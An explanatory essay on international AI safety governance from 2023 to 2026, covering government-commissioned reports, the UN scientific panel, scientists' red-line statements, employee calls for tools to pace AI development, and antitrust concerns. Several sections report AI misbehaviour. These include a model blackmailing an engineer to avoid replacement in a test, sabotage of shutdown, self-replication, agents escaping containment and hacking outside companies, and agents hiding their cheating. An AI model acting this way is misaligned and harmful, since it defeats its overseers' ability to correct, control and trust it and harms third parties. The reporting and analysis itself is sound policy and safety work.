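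Suppose a new model can read X-rays as well as a specialist and can also break into hospital computers. Under the Action Plan, its developer could publish it unless Beijing considered it sensitive. A clinic in Senegal with enough computing power could then run it without asking anyone, but so could a criminal. Under a policy like Bengio's, the clinic might use the model as an online service, whose operator can watch for misuse and block an attacker. The operator could also raise the price or cut the clinic off. Xinhua compares relying on such a service to renting space in someone else's walled garden.

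## Consensus that governments commission: the safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

Any rule about which models to restrict and which to share depends on how dangerous the models are. The Venice statement could not settle that question for governments, because its organisers chose the participants and its signers cited little evidence. Since November 2023, governments have also commissioned reports in which experts sum up the research and try to agree on what it means.

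### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria among the endorsers, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

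The governments wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned "unintended issues of control". They did not mention extinction, although Sunak, their host, had quoted the extinction statement a week earlier.

Their promises were weaker than their warning. They resolved to work together to understand the risks of frontier AI and to act "as appropriate", and they noted that national approaches might differ. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety that would serve "the public good", in the everyday sense of the phrase.

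More than 100 civil society organisations, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and several large trade union federations, had already signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, they objected that big technology companies dominated a closed event that had no place for workers and others likely to be affected by AI.

In a statement to Parliament, the British government listed among the summit's results a "State of the Science" report that Bengio would lead, though the declaration does not mention a scientific report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*.

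### How experts write the safety report

The UK government took some inspiration for the procedure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments approve the IPCC's main summary line by line, but none approves the text of the AI report.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out who decides what. The chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on scope, content and wording. Governments each nominate one expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts and must meet at least twice during the writing. The chair seeks the panel's agreement and, if that fails, decides alone. A panel member who still objects to the near-final version can ask for their view to be included in a footnote or an appendix.

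If a government's nominee objects to a sentence about AI helping novices make weapons, the chair can keep the sentence and record the objection in a footnote. At the IPCC, a government with the same objection could hold out for softer wording in the summary.

The rule against recommending policies is hard to keep. The 2026 edition has a heading stating that layering several safeguards "offers more robust risk management". This is a finding about engineering, but a regulator would read it as advice.

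Because the chair has so much power, the choice of advisers matters a great deal. Hinton and Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, advised on both editions. So did Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote an article questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority, and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the survey of AI researchers. Two other IDAIS convenors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, also advised on both. The staff came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and from Bengio's institute, Mila.

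Not all the government nominees were independent scientists. In 2025 the American nominee worked at the Commerce Department and the Kenyan one at a ministry, while China nominated Yi Zeng, who had signed all three IDAIS statements issued by then. According to the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, members are also to promote the findings in their own countries, which gives governments a reason to nominate people with access to ministers.

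### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition has a similar structure but a narrower subject.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who contributed | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 29 |
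| Organisations with a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
| Company reviewers | Zhipu AI, but not OpenAI | OpenAI, but no Chinese company |

(The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a policy body whose members are mostly rich countries.)

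The first edition added Mexico and New Zealand to the list of countries that met at Bletchley. The United States was the only country to leave between the editions, and none joined. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the same period. Governments could not change the content by withholding approval, so one that objected to it could protest only by leaving.

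Both editions sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the use of AI across the whole economy. The biggest change between them was the amount of evidence. In the second, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before.

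Other findings were less alarming. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, though they saw signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. They also concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control, but are improving at some of the necessary skills.

That conclusion was soon outdated. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reported that AI agents had escaped containment during assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents may not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, but they would have surprised anyone who had relied on its wording in February.

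The first edition had the same problem. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had passed a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note about the result. The second edition reports that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, an annual report can be wrong by a factor of three before the next one comes out, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the editions.

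Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people unprotected. They gave this dilemma as the reason for narrowing the second edition to emerging risks, where the science is least developed. They also wanted to leave the broader effects of AI on society to others, including the new UN panel.

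### Safety research that rivals can share

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to work out what research should be done next to fill gaps in the evidence. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers only technical research, not policy.

A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Five of them (Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Dawn Song and Xue Lan) had also signed in Venice. The committee drew on the safety report and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British institute. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the draft several times until it contained what Song and colleagues call "points of broad consensus". They do not mention a vote. This kind of process is good at finding topics that nobody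 objects to, but it gives participants little reason to remove any.

The Singapore Consensus groups its research priorities into three parts: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. Contributors, who took part as individuals, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, from Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories, and from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore.

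Companies that compete to build the best model can still have reason to cooperate on safety. Some safety research gives a company almost no advantage over its rivals, and an accident at one company harms the others too. Song and colleagues give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but share safety information and standards.

Suppose a developer has a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Giving the test away would cost the developer $1 million in lost advantage, while a disaster caused by a rival's model would cost it $500 million through new restrictions and frightened customers. If sharing makes such a disaster one percentage point less likely, the developer saves $5 million on average and should share. A training method that makes models both safer and more useful might cost $50 million to give away, so the developer would keep it to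 itself.

Song and colleagues gave carefully defined risk thresholds as their first example of something worth sharing. A company that publishes the level of ability at which it would stop a release reveals little about how it trains its models. Song and colleagues also prioritized infrastructure for secure testing, because it would let outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it.

The comparison with aircraft makers omits two differences. Aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft and demand the records of a crash, so Boeing and Airbus share information in an industry where accidents are hard to keep secret, while AI developers mostly choose what to disclose. A crash also kills the airline's own customers, whereas the victims of an AI-designed pathogen might never have heard of the company that developed the AI.

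Officials of Singapore's media and digital regulator called the agenda a "living document" that would change with the technology in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD. The second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026 and again had more than 100 contributors, this time from 13 countries. The steering committee had grown to 14 members and included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The most notable new contributors were staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appears in the first edition.

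The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience, meaning preparation for failure, a fourth part of the agenda. In 2025 it had been a subsection of the part on control. The 2026 document cites the growing number of incidents as evidence that prevention is not enough. New models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so that software has to be patched faster. Models that anyone can download were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can recall them.

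They also added a list of priorities for each area of policy. The things to share include filters that keep information about weapons out of training data, and reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Sharing such a filter fits the aircraft argument well, since it reveals only what a company leaves out of its data. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than its task requires and that people should be able to interrupt it.

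The 2026 group, much like the Venice signers, wrote that leaders should agree to share information and research "for the global public good". But it also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them, and it concluded that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

### The UN's scientific panel

The safety report has nominees from 29 countries, so most countries are not represented. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue where governments discuss the panel's annual report.

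The panel assesses the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and may publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Like the safety report, it does not prescribe policy. The resolution also bars it from covering military uses, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological threats where they concern armed forces.

According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for applications. The Secretary-General chose 40, taking into account expertise, region and sex. No country may have more than two members. China and the United States have two each, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people, has one.

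The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 states cast no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

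The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and did not want the UN to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a fear of what its reports might lead to. Ukraine's delegate made the narrower complaint that the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to focus on helping developing countries build their own expertise.

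The panel's members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs in March and had a preliminary report ready on 1 July, days before the first dialogue. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers a much wider range of subjects than the safety report. Its seven areas include the economy, human rights, culture and the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

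The panel wrote that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel considered the size of the risk poorly understood. It also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules are effective.

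One of the panel's main findings is that most countries lack the experts and computers to test a frontier model, so they depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. A report available to every government is more useful to Senegal, which has a member on the panel, than to Britain, which has its own institute. The panel has announced briefs on child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI rules.

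### Objections to the reports

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the first safety report within about a week of its publication. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argued that the report treats safety as a property of a model, when safety depends on the whole system in which people use the model. This view comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with dangerous software for decades.

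Two hospitals could use the same model to draft prescriptions and find that it gets 999 out of 1,000 right. In one hospital, a pharmacist checks every draft. In the other, overworked staff approve every draft unchecked, so the wrong prescription reaches a patient. Testing the model alone would not reveal that only the first hospital is safe, because the model is equally reliable in both. Dobbe even calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because a system meant for every use has no specific setting in which engineers could make it safe.

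Dobbe also complained that the report never explained how its list of risks was chosen. The report recommended system safety at the start of its chapter on managing risk but left it out of the executive summary.

The 2026 edition addresses part of this criticism. It names Dobbe among its informal reviewers, explains why it concentrates on emerging risks, and has chapters on institutional problems and on society's ability to absorb shocks. But it also drops bias, privacy and the environment, which moves it further from the broad view Dobbe wanted. The criticism is strongest for harms like the one in the hospital and weaker for a model that can design a pathogen, because that danger comes largely from what the model can do, whoever uses it.

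Critics of the UN panel have been more concerned with its independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel is supposed to record disagreement as well as agreement. Yet it published a "broad consensus" and noted only that no member had to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points divided the forty members or how many objected. The safety report's rule about footnotes is better in this respect, at least in principle.

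Governments are partly to blame. They could not agree on detailed working principles for the panel and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In February, Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for this five months later.

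They also asked who funds the panel. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, support it, but its report gives no amounts or conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, which had not published the declarations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Publishing the declarations would let readers judge how serious the reported conflicts are.

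They also complain that the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophe too much prominence, in line with the research of its best-known members. The report only partly supports this. Most of its seven areas have little to do with catastrophe, and the summary covers sexual abuse images and harm to mental health before loss of control. But the panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, so the suspicion is hard to dispel.

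The overlap in people is a more serious problem for anyone who counts these reports as separate confirmations of the danger. At least five of the panel's forty members, including Bengio, had worked on the safety report. The panel cites that report as a source, and the Singapore agenda builds on it. Bengio has had a leading role in all three projects and in IDAIS.

### What governments add and what they leave out

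A government finds it harder to ignore a report when its own nominee has commented on the drafts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel go further and, to win political support, let an advisory council change the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote. On a council of 30, any 20 members could have rewritten a sentence. The UN did not adopt this, and its officials neither review nor approve the panel's findings.

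Government backing seems to have restricted what these texts cover and recommend without weakening their descriptions of the dangers. Governments wrote of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley, and the UN panel used the same word. But neither the safety report nor the UN panel may recommend policies, and the panel must also leave out military uses of AI, which may include some of the most dangerous. The Venice signers, who needed no government's permission, could ask for registration, safety cases and a power to stop training.

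The co-chairs also spoke more freely outside the UN report than in it. The United Nations quoted Ressa in its press release as saying that the risks "to our species" were too high. Bengio told the Security Council that uncontrolled AI was an unprecedented threat and urged governments to act. A reader could conclude that the report is too mild, or that its other authors restrained two people with strong opinions.

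The US government, whose support matters most, backs neither the safety report nor the UN panel, while China backs both. According to the panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. American scientists still write for the safety report and sit on the UN panel, and American companies review drafts, so the evidence still reaches US officials, but they can treat it as other people's work.

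## Demands for limits, July 2025 to October 2026

The safety report and the UN panel are not allowed to tell governments what to forbid, but people who sign statements only for themselves can. Between July 2025 and October 2026, some of them demanded red lines that outsiders could verify, and others demanded a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work). In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow or stop AI development.

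### Shanghai, July 2025: signs of deception

IDAIS met for the fourth time in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main public event on AI. IDAIS lists 32 signatories to the resulting statement. They wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed most of the danger in the future.

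The signers mentioned models that can tell when someone is testing them, and one that tried to blackmail its developers. Anthropic had described the blackmail test in May. Its engineers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails showing that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of the runs in which the replacement supposedly shared Claude's values.

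In December 2024 one of the signatories, Xudong Pan of Fudan University, reported with colleagues that a freely downloadable model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 percent. It is debatable whether this crossed the Beijing red line on replication, because the red line exempts copying that people approve and help with, and the researchers had asked for the copies and supplied the software.

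*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the Shanghai statement, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs. Many people thought conversation with apes was close, until sceptics studied film of another chimpanzee and found that it was mostly copying its trainers. The paper argues that AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes and are too quick to see human motives in what a system does. In one experiment, for example, some AI models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that made clear the shutdown came first, the models allowed it.

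This criticism is stronger against the word "propensity" than against "capability". A staged test can show that a model is able to blackmail someone, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Better evidence about ordinary use came a year later, on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident was unscripted, and although it does not prove that the agents meant to deceive anyone, it harmed the companies whatever the agents intended.

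The Shanghai signers wanted developers to test models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted global red lines, which an international body would help to verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design. Most of this repeated earlier IDAIS statements, but the emphasis on verifiable behaviour was newer. If a red line prohibits AI systems from copying themselves to outside computers without permission, inspectors can look for breaches in network records. To enforce a ban on systems that are able to copy themselves, they would have to test for the ability, which a deceptive model may hide. But network records show a breach only after it has happened, so regulators would probably need red lines on both behaviour and ability.

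Nineteen of the 32 signatories had also signed in Venice. The new names included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy, a state think tank, advises on policy, helps write technical standards and promotes Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, so its staff are well placed to turn a red line into a test. Yi Zeng, who had signed the three earlier statements, is not on the list.

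After the technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

### London, April 2026: hackers and pathogens

IDAIS held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang again convened it, and all four signed the statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Ten days earlier, Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The signers therefore wrote mostly about people misusing AI and only briefly about loss of control.

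Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text of the statement, whose signers predicted that groups and individuals "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. The prediction is unusual for a consensus statement because it can be checked, in April 2027.

Their proposals were also more detailed than those from Shanghai. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability above which a model would need testing and a delayed release. These thresholds would be part of "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". During the delay, trusted defenders would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could use it. The signers thought delay especially important for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can undo such a release.

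For biology, the signers proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with officials getting early access to the most dangerous models. They said developers of downloadable models should remove the most hazardous biological knowledge from the training data. They also called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can fail if even one supplier doesn't do it, because a customer refused elsewhere could buy part of a virus from that supplier.

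The Venice signers had named no state, but the London signers gave the United States and China "a particular responsibility for coordination". They still set no numerical thresholds. The English text says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference looks like carelessness, but it also shows that the figures were rhetorical rather than calculated.

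### September 2025: a deadline for red lines

Between the two IDAIS meetings, a much larger group issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It asked governments for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines in operation and strong means of enforcing them.

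iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026* counted over 200 individual signatories and more than 70 supporting organisations. Three bodies coordinated the call: Russell's centre at Berkeley, a policy nonprofit called The Future Society, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which is separate from the American centre behind the extinction statement. Besides Hinton, Bengio and other prize-winning scientists, the signers included former heads of state and a few people from AI companies, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

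The call contains no specific red lines, which is the obvious objection to it. The organisers gave examples separately, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems to copy themselves. The signers asked only that governments agree on some lines, building on existing rules and company promises, and hold all advanced developers to those lines. This made the text easier to sign, because a human rights lawyer most worried about mass surveillance and a computer scientist most worried about loss of control could each expect their concern to end up on the list.

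But governments would have had about fifteen months to choose the lines, define them, and agree on inspections and penalties. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which describes a workshop on what the lines should be, shows how difficult just choosing them is. Participants discussed areas as different as children's safety, critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and justice. The organisers cautioned that the proposals "do not represent full consensus" and were only ideas that had won notable support.

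The areas are also hard to treat alike. "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is a short rule that applies to a few governments. A rule against AI that manipulates people has to distinguish manipulation from advertising, and it applies to thousands of companies. An agreement limited to the easy cases might be possible in fifteen months, but it would leave out most of what worried the signers.

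### October 2025: prohibition until two conditions are met

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement on superintelligence. It was almost as short as the one on extinction, but its signers demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably.

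According to a report from Fudan University, the statement had over 130,000 signatures by 5 February 2026, compared with just over 30,000 for the pause letter after almost three years. Its signers also covered a wider political range, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did one of the Pope's AI advisers and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who had been the most senior officer in the US armed forces. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again.

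These people probably had different reasons for signing. The statement's introduction mentions unemployment, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction, so readers of any politics could find a concern they shared. Such broad support helps persuade elected politicians, who can see that backing the demand would not lose them one side's votes. It is weaker evidence about the danger, because a broadcaster or a prince has no special knowledge of it. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Signing would have meant giving up a goal that several of them had announced publicly.

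Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The two conditions illustrate his objection. Polls can measure public support, and one that the institute published with the statement found that 64 percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Scientific consensus is harder to measure. By the numerical standard that Saeri and colleagues used, AI experts are far from agreeing on the chance of catastrophe, so a prohibition that depended on their agreement would last a very long time.

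It would also need a way to recognise superintelligence before somebody built it. The usual answer is to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, as the 2025 treaty proposal mentioned earlier does. But algorithms improve, so a limit strict enough today would be too loose in a few years, and one strict enough for the future would also stop harmless models now. Supporters of the statement can reply that it was meant to settle the aim and leave such details to legislators, which is how most laws begin. In that case it should count as a statement of what people want rather than a plan for achieving it.

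The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 came from a similar coalition, with Bannon, Rice and Mullen among its signers. It repeated the demand for a prohibition and made it part of a broader programme for American politics, with sections on keeping people in charge, concentrated power, human relationships, personal liberty and the legal accountability of AI companies. It also called for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy or improve themselves. This brought two of the Beijing scientists' concerns to an audience that had probably never heard of IDAIS.

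### July 2026: employees ask for a brake

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing much of the work of building AI. On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

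The signers warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) found more than 1,200 a day later, and the statement's website has since shown 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence; and the chief scientists of OpenAI,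 Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer American developer. Of the first twenty people listed, seven work for Anthropic, five for Google or Google DeepMind, three for Meta, three for OpenAI or its foundation, and one each for Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

In June 2024, four current OpenAI employees withheld their names from a letter about the right to warn the public. Signing this one was much safer for OpenAI employees because the company's chief scientist had signed it. OpenAI itself also supported the idea. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that "at some point in the future" the world may need to slow down AI. The 2023 pause letter had quoted a similar phrase from OpenAI and responded that this point had already arrived.

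### Why they did not ask for a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* gives two reasons for asking for tools. Companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they have no reliable way to slow down together. The failure of the pause letter supports both points.

Suppose two companies agree that AI agents may use no more than 20 percent of each company's chips for AI research. Each company needs to know how many chips the other has, including any it rents abroad. It also needs to know what the chips are used for, because a company could record research as work for customers. Inspectors would have to check this without seeing customers' data or research secrets. Both companies also need to know in advance what happens if one reaches 30 percent. Meeting these needs takes technical tools, such as software that classifies what a chip is being used for, and governance tools,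 such as an agreement about penalties. Most of these tools do not exist yet.

The tools take time to build. If they need two years and companies automate research in one, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have no tools ready when the evidence arrives. This is a reason to ask for them before anyone knows how serious the danger is.

The wording also allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign the same text. Someone who sees only a 5 percent chance that a way to slow AI development will ever be needed can still want one to exist. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that companies "must coordinate to slow down the race". Sutskever thought the measures would work only if they were international, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge"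 that coordination might be needed. The Center for AI Safety had given almost the same purpose for the extinction statement.

A sceptic can make the same complaint about both texts. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not oblige anyone to train a model more slowly, and the companies continued to compete. Schulman saw this difficulty and wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. If they do, the statement will look much more sincere. The number of signatures is small next to the workforce of Google alone, which is well over 100,000, but most of those employees do not build frontier models, and many of the people at the top of the list decide how their companies build them.

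Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter about military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They addressed their own companies, each of which could refuse a contract on its own. The July signers turned to the government because no company could solve their problem alone.

Days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter that instead urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed. In a statement responding to the letter, Anthropic denied ever having wanted to ban models with downloadable weights but warned of their misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

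A person could support both letters. Automated research at the frontier needs enormous numbers of chips, so governments could in principle limit it and leave smaller open models alone. The letters conflict once an open model is good enough to do that research, because anyone with enough chips could then run it outside the limits, and its developer could not recall it.

The request also looks different when seen from Beijing. The signers wanted an international effort but addressed only Washington, and the first twenty people listed all work for American companies or their subsidiaries. The Chinese business news service Yicai called the proposal a "brake" mechanism in its headline, and its article gave the statement's title as 掌控前沿技术, "Controlling Frontier Technology" (吕, 2026, *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*). A Chinese official who sees American companies asking their government to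 help control frontier technology could easily take the request for another export restriction.

### When restraint looks like collusion

Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

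The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it. Courts treat such an agreement between competitors as illegal in itself, without asking whether the bakers had a good reason. On this view, AI companies that agree to delay better models are restricting supply in the same way. The penalties can be large because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million and the companies would owe them $720 million.

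Good motives are a poor defence for agreements that restrict competition. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and a private group could not decide otherwise.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies can legally reach the same opinion separately and say so in public, but public remarks can be evidence of a secret understanding. In a long-running case against US airlines, passengers pointed out that executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline", meaning fewer seats and higher fares. In 2023 a judge ruled that the claims against two of the airlines were strong enough for a trial. AI executives who praise restraint could face the same argument.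 But the airlines did limit their seats, while AI companies have released new models throughout 2026. The AI companies seem to have shown very little restraint, which is probably the biggest weakness in the subscribers' case.

The law also protects people who ask the government to act. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railway companies could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, because everyone has the right to petition the government. *Pacing the Frontier* benefits from this rule, since its signers asked the US government for help and made no promises to one another. The rule would not protect the companies if they slowed down together without waiting for a law.

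Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without fear of such lawsuits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of work. Companies can test one another's models without restricting what anyone sells, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do so earlier in the year. Discussing when to delay the next model is much closer to the bakers' agreement, and Amodei's concern is more convincing there.

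Opponents of a waiver fear that companies would use safety talks to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, has published the views of antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance has a serious weakness, though, because private customers can still sue even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to prosecute a particular plan. Private customers were the ones who sued in September.

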